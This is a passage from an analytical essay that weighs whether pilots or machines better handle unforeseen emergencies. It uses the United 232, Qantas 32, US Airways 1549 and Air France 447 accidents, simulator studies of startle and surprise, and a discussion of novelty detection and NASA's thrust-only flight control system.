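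The crew had no procedure for this failure because the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had all considered a total loss of hydraulics too unlikely to need one. In the closest simulator exercise, two of the three hydraulic systems failed and the remaining one still moved the control surfaces.

Steering with the engines was not historically new. In 1985 a Boeing 747 lost all four of its hydraulic systems over Japan, and its crew tried to control it with uneven thrust before it crashed, killing more than 500 people. If the United crew did not have that attempt in mind, their solution was creative in Boden's psychological sense. Pilots could also reason their way to it, since anyone qualified on a multi-engine aircraft knows that uneven thrust makes it turn. Pilots normally have to counteract this effect, but the United crew used it as their only means of control.

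Much of the crew's other work came from their training. They ran the engine shutdown checklist, tried the backup hydraulic pump, dumped fuel and lowered the landing gear by the alternate method. The instructor knew from landings without flaps that they would have to control the descent with engine power. The NTSB also thought the pilots' cooperation showed the value of the teamwork training United had been giving for a decade. Once the pilots had the basic idea, they improvised, changing the thrust continually because no steady setting would hold the aircraft on its path.

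Automation contributed very little. The autopilot had been flying the aircraft, but it steered by moving the control surfaces that had just lost power. Near the end, an alarm warned the crew that they were sinking too fast. Engineers later showed that a computer could land an airliner using only engine thrust, but no such system was on board.

Afterwards, the NTSB had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same failure in a simulator. They could control the speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but found it virtually impossible to control them all at once. The investigators concluded that nobody could have successfully landed the damaged aircraft on a runway, and that training would not have helped. The crew's response did not achieve a safe landing, but it was effective because it brought an aircraft with no working flight controls to an airport,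 where rescue crews could reach the survivors immediately.

### Qantas 32: many failures with a procedure for each

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) describes damage to about 650 wires, which degraded the hydraulics, electrical supply, brakes, fuel system, flight controls and the control of the other engines.

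The event was novel for the engineers. The damage went beyond what the certification guidance had led designers to expect, and the engine behaved in a way its manufacturer had not anticipated. To assess the danger from a burst disc, designers had traced the paths of possible fragments, mostly considering one large piece at a time. In this case, one piece cut wiring in the front of the wing, and another cut wiring under the fuselage that backed up some of the same systems.

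The situation was less novel for the pilots, because the aircraft's monitoring system broke it down into parts. When a sensor detected a fault, a screen displayed a message and the steps to take. Each procedure had been written in advance, though nobody had planned for so many at once. The crew judged that the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they stayed in a holding pattern near the airport and worked through the list, which took about 50 minutes.

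The crew used their judgement about whether a prepared response still applied. After a series of fuel warnings, they decided against transferring any more fuel between tanks because they could not be sure that the fuel system was intact. Before the approach, they also flew the aircraft by hand to check that they could control it, and repeated the check each time they changed its configuration for landing.

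To check whether the runway was long enough, the pilots entered nine failed systems and the maximum permitted landing weight into the landing software, which returned "no result". They tried again with the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, and the software calculated that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare. It ended up stopping with about 150. A heavier aircraft needs more room, but the software applied a safety margin for each of the nine failures when the weight was at or below the maximum, and only one margin when it was above. The pilots solved the problem by correcting an input, which took persistence more than creativity.

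The captain, Richard de Crespigny, wrote in his memoir *QF32* (2012) that he asked what still worked instead of what had failed. Framing a problem in a new way can be creative even if every step that follows is standard, because it changes which information matters and when the job is done. But the crew's actions can be explained without creative reframing. After finishing the alert procedures, they assessed which systems still functioned, as a careful crew would before any abnormal landing. The ATSB found that the crew had worked as a competent team "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". It thought that the usual two pilots would probably have responded in much the same way without the three extra pilots in the cockpit, though perhaps more slowly.

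On this flight, the automation detected the failures, displayed the procedures and calculated the landing distance, and the autopilot flew the aircraft while the crew worked. The automatic thrust control had failed, so the captain managed the engines by hand. The autopilot disconnected twice during the approach, the second time at about 800 feet, and the captain flew the rest of the way manually.

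The problem with no prepared answer came after the landing, when the outer left engine would not stop and fuel was leaking from the wing near it. The pilots tried the engine's master switch, the emergency fire controls and the extinguishers, and then, on the advice of the airline's maintenance staff, circuit breakers and fuel valves. Maintenance staff who came out to the aircraft also failed to stop the engine. The airport's firefighters had no procedure for shutting down a runaway engine. They tried water alone, which failed, and then drowned the engine with foam about three hours after touchdown. This was not a first either, since firefighters in Tahiti had stopped a Boeing 747's engine with foam and water in 1993.

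### US Airways 1549: choosing the river

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board struck a flock of Canada geese shortly after taking off from LaGuardia airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust. About three and a half minutes later, the aircraft landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

Airbus and the airlines had prepared for the loss of both engines, but at a higher altitude. Airbus had written its three-page checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where aircraft spend most of their time. One early step called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214. The crew got through about a third of the checklist and never reached the part on landing on water. In the airline's simulator exercise, the engines failed at 25,000 feet and the crew always restarted one. Pilots learned about landing on water only in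 the classroom, from a presentation that assumed at least one working engine.

The first officer had only 37 hours on the A320, but this may have helped. Having just finished training, he knew at once that this failure was one of six for which pilots had to use the printed handbook instead of the screen, and he had it out when the captain asked for it, about 17 seconds after the birds struck. He then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that no pilot could have restored. The engines' control computers could detect a problem but could not show the crew that a restart was impossible. Computers that could do so would have given the crew more time to think.

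The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, made a more useful departure from the checklist when he started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity, within about ten seconds of the strike. This step came so late in the checklist that the crew would not have reached it in time. Its power kept the flight computers in their normal mode, in which they prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. He knew this step and changed only when to do it, so it was an adaptation. He also used less flap than the checklist specified for ditching, because he worried that the drag from more flap would leave too little energy to slow the descent at the end.

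Choosing where to land required judgement. The controller offered runways at LaGuardia and at Teterboro in New Jersey. Sullenberger later explained that turning back to LaGuardia would have been irrevocable, because if the aircraft fell short, it could only come down in a city. Teterboro was too far, but the river was long, wide and smooth. About a minute after the strike, he told the controller that they might end up in the river. Shortly before touchdown, he asked the first officer, "got any ideas?", and the first officer answered, "actually not".

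The NTSB tested this choice in an engineering simulator. Fully briefed pilots tried to glide to an airport in runs that began just before the loss of thrust. Eight of the fifteen runs with usable data ended in a successful landing. The pilots succeeded in five of seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six at its runway 22 and one of two at Teterboro. In every successful run, the pilot turned towards the airport immediately. An additional attempt at runway 13 failed after the investigators had the pilot wait 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened and decide what to do.

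When the simulator results came out, MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) said that the captain could have made it back safely. The article also quoted a submission in which Airbus called a return to runway 13 technically feasible but endorsed the pilots' decision to ditch. These views are compatible because a return was possible only for someone who already knew that the thrust was gone for good. Only one run included a delay, so it is weak evidence of exactly how long a return remained possible. But even with advance knowledge and no delay, the simulator pilots failed in nearly half the runs, and a failure over Manhattan could also have killed people on the ground. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival.

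Automation both helped and distracted the crew. The flight computers kept the aircraft from stalling, but in the final seconds they reduced the effect of the captain's attempts to raise the nose. The collision avoidance system issued an instruction about a helicopter below, and the ground warning systems sounded 15 alerts as the aircraft descended towards the water where the crew intended to land. The systems worked as designed, but the design did not allow for a deliberate landing on water unless the crew completed a checklist step to silence the warnings.

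### The kind of novelty the second premise needs

On all three flights, somebody had prepared for a similar event, but the preparation relied on a false assumption. On United 232, the assumption was that one hydraulic system would survive; on Qantas 32, that a burst disc would do less widespread damage; and on US Airways 1549, that the engines would fail at high altitude. Novel situations in aviation often arise this way, so a crew may first have to notice that a familiar response no longer fits.

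Situations that are new only to the pilot give the second premise little support. If a manual already contains a good response, the pilot needs better training or a quicker way to find it, and a computer that stores the response might work better than either. Situations that are new only to the machine are a stronger reason to keep people involved, because pilots who know about parallel approaches outperform a system whose model omits such approaches. But these pilots succeed because of their preparation, and engineers can remove their advantage by adding the missing case to the model.

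The premise requires situations in which the people, procedures and software have no working response that can be found in time. A situation can still qualify if someone elsewhere once thought of the answer. For example, the Japanese crew's attempt in 1985 did not give United's pilots a procedure in 1989. It also does not matter whether people respond with creativity, judgement or improvisation, as long as they do better than a machine would.

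By this standard, United 232 is the clearest case. US Airways 1549 qualifies in part, because the crew had no checklist they could finish, although landing on the river was a known option. While Qantas 32 was in the air, it mostly tested how well people manage many prepared responses at once. These flights show that people can sometimes cope without a prepared response, but not whether they do so better than a machine, because no machine attempted to take over any of the flights.

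Such cases also stop being novel once engineers and regulators have studied them. After the Sioux City crash, the manufacturer sent every DC-10 operator advice on flying without hydraulics, and the FAA ordered a modification to preserve some control after similar damage. After the Hudson ditching, the NTSB asked for checklists for losing both engines at low altitude. Testing a pilot against a computer in either emergency today would largely measure how well each had been prepared.

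## How often and how well people handle the unexpected

People remember United 232, Qantas 32 and US Airways 1549 because the crews did so well, so these flights cannot show how often crews cope when their preparation is not enough. Research on ordinary flights suggests that pilots and controllers adjust to small surprises every day, nearly always successfully. Simulator experiments suggest that pilots handle even familiar emergencies worse when they come without warning. Both findings are relevant to the second premise, that people outperform machines in situations nobody prepared for, but neither is a direct test of it.

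### The estimate of 157,000 interventions

People who argue for keeping pilots often say that for every accident to which human error contributes, pilots step in about 157,000 times to keep flights safe. A NASA research team used three numbers to calculate this ratio in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union.

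1. Between 2007 and 2016, jets worldwide made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident.
2. Trained observers riding in cockpits found that pilots managed an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights.
3. Human error plays a part in 80% of accidents. The article does not print this number, but Holbrook and colleagues give it as an upper estimate in their NASA memorandum, and it reproduces the team's result.

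Pilots manage about 125,800 malfunctions for each accident (20% of 629,000). Only 80% of accidents involve human error, so pilots manage about 157,250 malfunctions for each accident of that kind (125,800 ÷ 0.8).

The NASA team called this a "thought exercise", but others quote it with fewer reservations. BALPA, the British pilots' union, presents it as a NASA study's estimate and mentions only pilots' errors, although mechanics and controllers can also make errors that lead to accidents.

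The arithmetic is right, but "kept flights safe" overstates the pilots' role. Airliners have backup systems, so a single failure seldom endangers them. If every one of those malfunctions would have caused an accident without the pilots, they would be preventing a crash on one flight in five. If one malfunction in 1,000 would have caused an accident had the crew ignored it, pilots would prevent 157 accidents for each one involving human error. If the share were one in 100,000, they would prevent between one and two. The whole argument depends on this share, which the calculation leaves out.

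The ratio also compares every malfunction that a crew managed, however minor, with only those human errors that contributed to an accident. Pilots make mistakes on normal flights too, but they or someone else usually catches them in time. The ratio leaves those mistakes out, and including them would make it much smaller.

The figure can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with pilots. BALPA quotes a more recent accident rate from the airlines' trade association, one in 810,000 flights between 2018 and 2022, and with that rate the same calculation gives 202,500 interventions. Safer runways or better warning systems would raise the figure even if pilots had not improved. If engineers halved the number of malfunctions, the figure would fall by half and pilots would look less valuable, though they would be just as good.

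For the second premise, the most serious problem is that the figure does not separate novel problems from familiar ones. Crews handle many malfunctions by working through a checklist, so some of the credit belongs to the engineers who wrote it. These numbers don't show how many of the 157,250 malfunctions lacked a prepared response. The count also leaves out surprises that are not malfunctions, such as a sudden storm or a blocked runway, and some of those might be novel.

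### What accident figures leave out

The NASA team still had a good reason to try the calculation. Accident investigators study the few flights on which people failed, but hardly anyone studies the millions on which they succeeded. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Recognizing and Understanding Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, Holbrook (2020) objects that planners have used the 80% figure to justify a future with far fewer people in control. Holbrook's team cites Uber's 2016 plan for air taxis, in which Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators should move to full autonomy as quickly as possible.

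That conclusion follows only if the replacement can also do everything pilots do on the other flights. Holbrook and colleagues compare the mistake to one that the statistician Abraham Wald corrected during the Second World War. Allied planners had mapped the bullet holes in aircraft that came back from missions and at first assumed the places with the most holes needed armour. Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

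The 157,250 figure is more useful as a threshold. Suppose a machine replaced pilots and removed every accident involving human error. Over 629,000 flights, it would prevent 0.8 accidents on average, but it would also have to handle 125,800 malfunctions that pilots now manage. If more than one in 157,250 of those malfunctions led to an accident, flying would become more dangerous. This standard is demanding, and it applies even if most of the malfunctions are routine. The calculation also favors the machine, because it assumes the machine would make no fatal errors of any other kind.

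Samu and Kiernan (2025), in *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management*, write that every flight without an incident owes part of its success to human capabilities. As long as every airliner has pilots, no observation could count against this claim. A test would have to identify specific human actions and estimate what would have happened without them.

### What pilots and controllers do on ordinary days

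Holbrook and colleagues tried to take the first of those steps. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport and asked each to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine flying. They also interviewed 12 tower controllers, who averaged 33 years of experience. The controllers filled in a questionnaire and discussed their methods in groups of four.

Most of the pilots' stories were about modest actions. Some had changed speed to suit a slower aircraft ahead. Pilots who had struck a bird reported it on the shared radio frequency, which added to their own work and helped only the crews behind them. Others compared the time they had with the time they needed and looked for ways to get more. They prepared a second plan and decided beforehand what would make them switch to it. Sometimes they waited to act because they lacked information and a wrong move could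 have made things worse.

The controllers said they improvised often. Nine of the 12 said they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specified at least once a week, and seven of those nine said they did so daily. Controllers work several sessions in an eight-hour shift, and eight of the 12 said they used their judgement to improvise on standard procedures at least once per session. Only three said they invented new procedures or techniques that often. Adapting a procedure seems to be much more common than inventing one, even among people with decades of practice.

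These answers come from a small group of volunteers describing their own good work. The controllers had just seen a presentation on resilience, the quality the researchers were looking for. The researchers defined resilience as adjusting to both expected and unexpected conditions to keep operations going, which includes much ordinary competence.

Records from aircraft don't depend on people's memories, which can be flattering. Researchers took 1,000 flights, half of which had been too fast when they descended through 1,000 feet, and trained a machine-learning program to identify earlier patterns that tended to lead to excess speed. They then searched the other flights for moments when the program rated the risk as high and the rating later dropped. On one flight, the aircraft was descending unusually steeply and gaining speed until the pilot slowed the descent. The airspeed then held steady,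 and the aircraft was within limits at 1,000 feet.

This shows that a computer can find successful corrections in data that airlines already collect, but not how common they are, because the researchers presented two flights as examples and did not count the rest. The aircraft were also not in danger, and the researchers say that the states the program picked out are not unsafe in themselves.

In another test, they looked at 980 departures from Barcelona. Pilots must move the rudder and other control surfaces through their full range before take-off, but they may choose when. Nearly half of the crews (478) did it at the same right-angle turn onto the taxiway beside the runway, and none did it before starting to taxi. The team suggests that pilots at that turn could probably see the take-off queue, so they could judge the time left, and had no more navigating to do, so they had attention to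 spare. That is plausible, but local habit could produce the same pattern, and flight data do not record pilots' reasons.

Larger studies confirm that flights seldom go exactly as planned. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully followed the published arrival route and altitudes. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a report for the FAA, cite observations and interviews by American Airlines, in which crews had to adapt standard rules or procedures on 42% of the airline's flights because of weather, air traffic control or technical trouble.

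People handle the unexpected very often, if "unexpected" means any departure from the day's plan. Most of these departures are familiar to an experienced pilot, and many come from a controller's instruction. They are good evidence that published procedures do not describe the whole job, so an engineer who automated only the procedures would leave out much of what pilots do. But frequent success with familiar variations is little help in predicting how the same people would do in a situation that was new to everyone.

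### Known emergencies at unexpected moments

Experiments can test pilots under more severe conditions than most will ever meet in service. Psychologists who run such tests distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and comes with a burst of stress. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. An instrument reading that slowly drifts from the true value can surprise a pilot without startling them.

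In an experiment published in 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented the way pilots practise them in training. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills never require pilots to recognise an emergency, because everyone knows which one is coming.

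Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots in this experiment had really been surprised. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) pointed out this weakness in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* and designed a test that included such a check. They recruited 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. All practised recovering from stalls just before the test. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

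Each pilot then flew through the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Each time, a sudden tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds. Before the expected stall, the researchers told the pilot that it would happen at a certain landmark. Before the surprise stall, they pretended that the stall exercises were over and that the next part would be about illusions of movement. As the stall began, they had the pilot look away from the instruments to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first and half had it second, so that practice would not favour either condition.

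The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. Their own ratings and physiological measurements confirmed that the trick had worked, and that it had increased surprise more than startle. They had done the same recovery several times within the hour, so lack of recent practice is a less likely explanation. The sickness scale may account for some of the difference, however, because pilots who were looking away from the instruments were distracted as well as surprised.

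Later work suggests that startle may impair pilots more than surprise does. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios alone in a simulator. Some scenarios included a shock, such as a lightning strike or cargo sliding noisily towards the tail. Others had a quiet failure, such as a display going dark, and two had no failure. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. The more startled they reported being, the more slowly they answered. The researchers found no significant link between surprise and response speed.

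This does not overturn the stall experiment. Chen and colleagues measured how quickly pilots did a side task, which they were told to give only the attention they didn't need for flying. Landman and colleagues measured whether pilots carried out a recovery properly. A surprised pilot might process numbers at the usual speed and still act on a wrong idea of what the aircraft is doing. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, warns that startled or surprised pilots can drop procedures they know well and do the first thing that comes to mind.

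All these emergencies had a known remedy, so none was novel in the sense the second premise requires. The experiments are still relevant to that premise, because a situation that nobody prepared for will usually surprise the crew too. Before the crew can invent a solution, they have to notice that something is wrong, get over the shock and give up their first explanation. The results show that trained people often have trouble with those steps, but the researchers tested only people, so we can't conclude that a machine would do better.

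### Air France 447

An accident on 1 June 2009 made startle and surprise a central concern for regulators. An Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at cruising altitude.

One pilot made large, rapid movements to keep the wings level and pulled the nose up to as much as 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft eventually stalled, the crew never recovered it, and all 228 people on board died. Sarter and colleagues think startle may have contributed to those first movements, though nobody can measure a pilot's state of mind after a crash.

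The engines and flight controls were working, so this crew had a far more flyable aircraft than the crew of United 232. They also had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. They needed to recognise a known problem in a confusing form, which Casner's pilots found hard in the simulator. But the flight is a poor argument for automation, because the autopilot could not handle the missing data either. It disconnected, and the pilots had to take over with no time to prepare.

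### Five flights without engine power

To find out why some crews do well, Sarter and colleagues compared five flights that lost power in both engines. On the last flight in the table, only one engine failed, and the crew then shut down the other by mistake.

| Flight | How the engines stopped | Height | Pilots | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | Water from a thunderstorm | 16,500 feet | 3 | 1 minor injury among 45 people |
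| Air Transat 236 | Fuel leak | 39,000 and 33,000 feet | 2 | 2 serious and 16 minor injuries among 306 people |
| SAS 751 | Ice, just after take-off | About 3,000 feet | 3 | 8 serious and 84 minor injuries among 129 people |
| Tuninter 1153 | Fuel ran out unnoticed | 23,000 and 21,900 feet | 2 | 16 deaths among 39 people |
| TransAsia 235 | One failed and the crew shut down the other | About 1,500 feet | 2 and an observer | 43 deaths among 58 people |

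Height does not explain the outcomes. SAS 751 lost its engines at about 3,000 feet and everyone lived, while Tuninter 1153 was high enough to glide for 16 minutes but had to land in the sea, 23 nautical miles from Palermo's airport. The number of pilots does not explain the outcomes either, since Air Transat's two pilots did well and TransAsia's two did badly even with an observer present. Total experience is not a clear guide, because the captain of SAS 751 had about 8,000 flying hours and the captain of Tuninter 1153 had about 7,200.

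Sarter and colleagues emphasize calm and communication more. On the three flights without deaths, the pilots worked well with each other and with air traffic control, and showed no sign of panic. On Tuninter 1153, the crew had to repeat requests because the controller's English was limited, and one of the pilots began to pray. The TransAsia pilots acted without checking with each other and made their distress call only about a minute before the crash.

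These differences are suggestive, but five accidents are too few to separate their possible causes. The aircraft types and the places where they came down also varied. The researchers knew how each flight had ended when they judged how calm its crew had been. A prayer that sounds like panic after a fatal crash might have sounded like composure if everyone had survived.

### What a good response depends on

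Whether people's flexibility is any use in an emergency seems to depend on four things: time, information, practice and a second crew member.

Startled people need time to recover. Sarter and colleagues report that startle usually disrupts movement for only a few tenths of a second but can impair thinking for 30 seconds, and sometimes for 60. In one simulator study they cite, startled pilots took about five seconds longer to abandon a landing when they should have. A collision avoidance warning can begin and end within 30 seconds, so the pilot's thinking may be impaired for the whole encounter, whereas the crew of United 232 had 44 minutes to recover and respond. The startle figures are averages, and the captain of US Airways 1549 usefully departed from the checklist within about ten seconds, but designers cannot count on every captain to do that.

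Working out what has gone wrong takes longer still. In one Dutch simulator test, the airspeed reading began to diverge from the true speed just after take-off. The airline pilots who identified the fault took about two minutes on average. A crew that can climb, slow down or circle near an airport can gain that time, which may be why so many of the strategies in Holbrook's interviews involved keeping time in reserve.

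Having plenty of time helps a crew little if their information is wrong. Mechanics had fitted Tuninter 1153 with fuel gauges meant for a smaller aircraft. The gauges still showed enough fuel after both engines had stopped, so the crew spent much of the glide trying to restart engines that had no fuel.

People can also notice things the instruments do not show. Sarter and colleagues studied 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented something worse. In one, on Southwest 1380, part of an engine broke away, damaged the aircraft and smashed a cabin window. The captain felt heavy vibration and drag through the controls, so she flew more slowly than the usual emergency descent speed and used less flap than the checklist called for. The handbook gave no landing speed for that combination. She added 20 knots to the 160 given for the normal setting and landed safely, though one passenger had suffered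 fatal injuries when the window broke. On Air France 66, the pilots learned more about a damaged engine by having a colleague look at it from an upper-deck window.

The researchers chose those 14 accidents because the crews had done well, so the accidents can't be used to estimate how often crews fail. They do show what successful crews had to work with. Several crews made small, sensible changes to an existing procedure because they knew something about the aircraft that the procedure's writers could not have known. Others had no procedure to adapt and had to improvise. When both engines of British Airways 38 failed to deliver enough power on final approach, the captain reduced the flap setting, which extended the glide enough to clear an array of antennas in front of the runway.

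Researchers have directly measured the difference that practice makes. In the Dutch experiment, 20 airline pilots trained for about half an hour to handle engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same exercises in blocks. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures, varied the timing and the wind, and explained each problem only after the pilots had tried to solve it.

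In the surprise test that followed, the right engine gradually lost most of its thrust after the take-off run had begun, and later the rudder became much less effective. At low speed, adding power on the good engine made the aircraft harder to control, so the pilots had to combine what they had learned in a new way. Nine of the ten pilots whose training had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with only two of the ten in the other group. Four lost control in the air, and some made matters worse by adding power.

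This experiment is some of the best evidence that people can prepare for situations they have never met, but it also shows that the preparation can be narrow. The two groups did about equally well in the separate test with the false airspeed reading, which had nothing to do with uneven thrust. Varied practice had taught the pilots how an aircraft with uneven thrust behaves, but there was no sign that it had made them better at handling surprises in general. The groups were small, and because the test followed soon after the training, the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

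Landman (2023) compared pilots who trained by bringing on a stall themselves with pilots who trained by recovering at once from a stall already under way. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure. Experiencing how a stall develops seemed to help, even though training pilots to react at once is closer to the official procedure.

A second crew member can catch what a startled colleague misses. In a simulator study that Sarter and colleagues cite, airspeed readings became unreliable, as they had on Air France 447, and a warning light came on. In 33% of cases, a pilot flying alone noticed the light before a more obvious alarm sounded. Two-pilot crews did so in 67% of cases.

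Sometimes two pilots were not enough. In half of the 14 accidents, extra pilots who happened to be on board helped the crew by flying, reading checklists or looking at the damage. Airlines cannot count on this for every flight, and more people in the cockpit help only if they check each other's work. The pilots of TransAsia 235 had an observer with them, but they still shut down the working engine without cross-checking which one had failed.

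## Whether machines can handle novel situations

Surprise makes trained pilots worse at handling emergencies, but that is a reason to rely on machines only if machines would do better. Skeptics often say that a machine can do only what somebody programmed it to do. This objection conflates two claims. The first is that machines cannot respond well to a situation nobody prepared them for, and several machines have already done things that count against it. The second is that machines sometimes can, but nobody can yet show that they would do so reliably enough to carry passengers. Proving reliability would remain a problem even if machines became very good at handling surprises.

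### Where programmed logic stops working

A program reduces each situation to measurements that its designers chose. If two situations produce the same measurements, the program responds identically to both, even if they differ in other ways. On US Airways 1549, the ground warning systems reacted because the aircraft was getting too close to the surface. Their measurements would have been the same whether the crew was about to crash by accident or landing on the river on purpose.

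Pilots could switch the warnings off, but according to the NTSB, the instruction to do so was in a separate ditching checklist for flights with at least one working engine. In 2005, Airbus added ditching steps to the checklist for losing both engines but left that instruction out. The software relied on pilots to supply a fact it could not measure, but this checklist did not tell them to do so.

A program may also have no useful action available. The autopilot on United 232, for example, could steer only with the control surfaces, which had lost hydraulic power.

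Programs can handle situations that nobody listed individually. ACAS X, for example, has answers for millions of them, but it tries only the kinds of solution its designers planned for. Fitts and colleagues described this limit in 1951.

### Outside the training data

Training adjusts the numbers inside a machine-learning model until its outputs fit a set of examples, but a good fit does not guarantee sensible outputs for inputs very different from those examples.

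Suppose an aircraft's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so that it needs 1,000 metres to stop from 120 knots and 1,361 metres from 140 knots. A very simple model trained only on landings between those speeds might learn a straight line through the two points. Within that range the line is never wrong by more than about 7 metres, so the model would pass any test that used ordinary landings. At 215 knots, roughly the speed at which United 232 touched down, the line predicts 2,715 metres, but the aircraft would need 3,210.

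Large models can learn far more complicated patterns than smaller ones, but they are also less reliable in situations their training data doesn't cover. Engineers usually respond by collecting more varied examples. This works for fast landings, but not for circumstances that nobody has recorded or thought to simulate. When a model has learned from much of the world's text, it is also hard to tell which situations its training data leaves out.

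In 2014, the National Research Council expected learning to help machines handle unanticipated situations. Its report on autonomy in aviation rated advanced automation's robustness to these situations as "limited", but said that advanced autonomous systems, whose behaviour comes from experience, would "usually" be robust to them. The Council also warned that such autonomous systems might make mistakes in perception and judgment. The ratings were part of the panel's description of autonomy and were not based on tests.

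### Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

If a machine could recognise an unfamiliar situation, it could alert a person who could help or switch to a safer mode. Engineers build novelty detectors for this purpose. A detector measures how far a new input lies from the training data and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold.

Take two engine readings that normally rise and fall together, such as rotation speed and fuel flow. Let x and y be the number of standard deviations by which each differs from its average, and let r be their correlation, here 0.95. A common measure of distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, is

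D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

D² is about 4 if both readings are two standard deviations high, but 160 if one is two standard deviations high and the other is two low. Neither reading would look alarming by itself, but the detector flags the combination because it is very unusual.

The threshold is harder to choose. If ordinary readings follow a bell-shaped pattern, 1% of them will have a D² above 9.2. A detector that checks once a second with that threshold would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 27.6 would cut this to about one false alarm in 278 hours, but the detector would then miss every real problem that scores between 9.2 and 27.6.

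A detector can also miss a problem because the measurements look normal. On Tuninter 1153, the gauges showed believable amounts of fuel as the tanks emptied. Only a comparison with other information could have exposed the error. In *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017) mention that they built software to make such comparisons and applied it successfully to data from Tuninter 1153 and Air France 447. But engineers had to define the error patterns it looks for, and investigators had already explained both accidents by then.

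No simple distance measures how similar two images are, and the same is true of other complex data, so some detectors use the model's confidence instead. Suppose a model can label a surface as a runway, a road or a river, and gives these labels scores of 8, 2 and 1. The usual formula raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "runway" a confidence of 99.7%. The surface could still be a car park, because the percentage compares only the labels the model has. High confidence therefore does not mean that any of the labels is right.

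Other detectors estimate how probable an input is, given the training data. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that this can fail badly. Models they trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. Even a detector that works only flags an input as unusual, and a person or another system still has to find a response.

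### Landing on engine thrust alone

United 232's crew controlled the plane with its throttles, a response their autopilot could not have produced, and NASA engineers later turned this technique into software. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) describes earlier tests in which pilots tried to control many types of aircraft with the throttles alone, both in simulators and in the air. Pilots could keep every type roughly under control, but slow engine response and the phugoid, which the United crew also had to fight, made it extremely difficult to land safely on a runway.

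In NASA's system, the pilot uses the ordinary autopilot knobs to select a direction and an angle of climb or descent. A computer compares these with the aircraft's actual motion and adjusts the engines. It increases thrust on both sides to climb, reduces it to descend, and uses uneven thrust to turn. Because the computer continually makes small corrections, it can damp the phugoid before it grows. The engineers installed the system by changing the software in the aircraft's existing computers.

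On 29 August 1995, the research pilot Gordon Fullerton used the system to land an MD-11 airliner with engine thrust as the only means of control. According to NASA, nobody had landed a transport aircraft this way before. In 25 hours of flight tests, the team made three landings, including hands-off ones in which the software followed a runway's radio guidance beam. In smooth air, the system held the selected angle of descent to within half a degree. All sixteen pilots who flew demonstrations made a successful approach on their first try when the software followed the beam. The engineers had designed the system for speeds of 150 to 200 knots below 15,000 feet, but it also performed adequately at 360 knots and at 30,000 feet.

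Conditions were easier than they had been for United 232. The MD-11 was undamaged, while the United crew needed about twice as much thrust from the right engine as from the left to keep the wings level. The engineers turned off all the hydraulics only at altitude, for 25 minutes. Their simulations had predicted that the aircraft's speed would then settle 20 knots higher, but it settled 20 knots lower. In another simulation, two pilots who had never seen the system used it to descend to within 20 feet of the runway, but the aircraft then floated too far and they had to go around. The landing logic worked for one flap setting and needed more tuning for others.

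Even so, the software performed a task that the NTSB had found virtually impossible for pilots in simulations of United 232's failure. A situation that once required human improvisation therefore need not always require it. This does not show that a machine could have thought of the solution in 1989, because people noticed that thrust could steer an aircraft before they wrote the program, and by 1995 the problem was no longer novel to anyone involved.

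Crews can benefit from the same kind of study. In 1974 an American B-52 bomber lost hydraulic control of its tail, and the crew crashed while trying to land with help from the throttles. Test pilots then worked out a better method. When another B-52 had a similar failure in 1981, its crew used that method and landed hard but without injuries.

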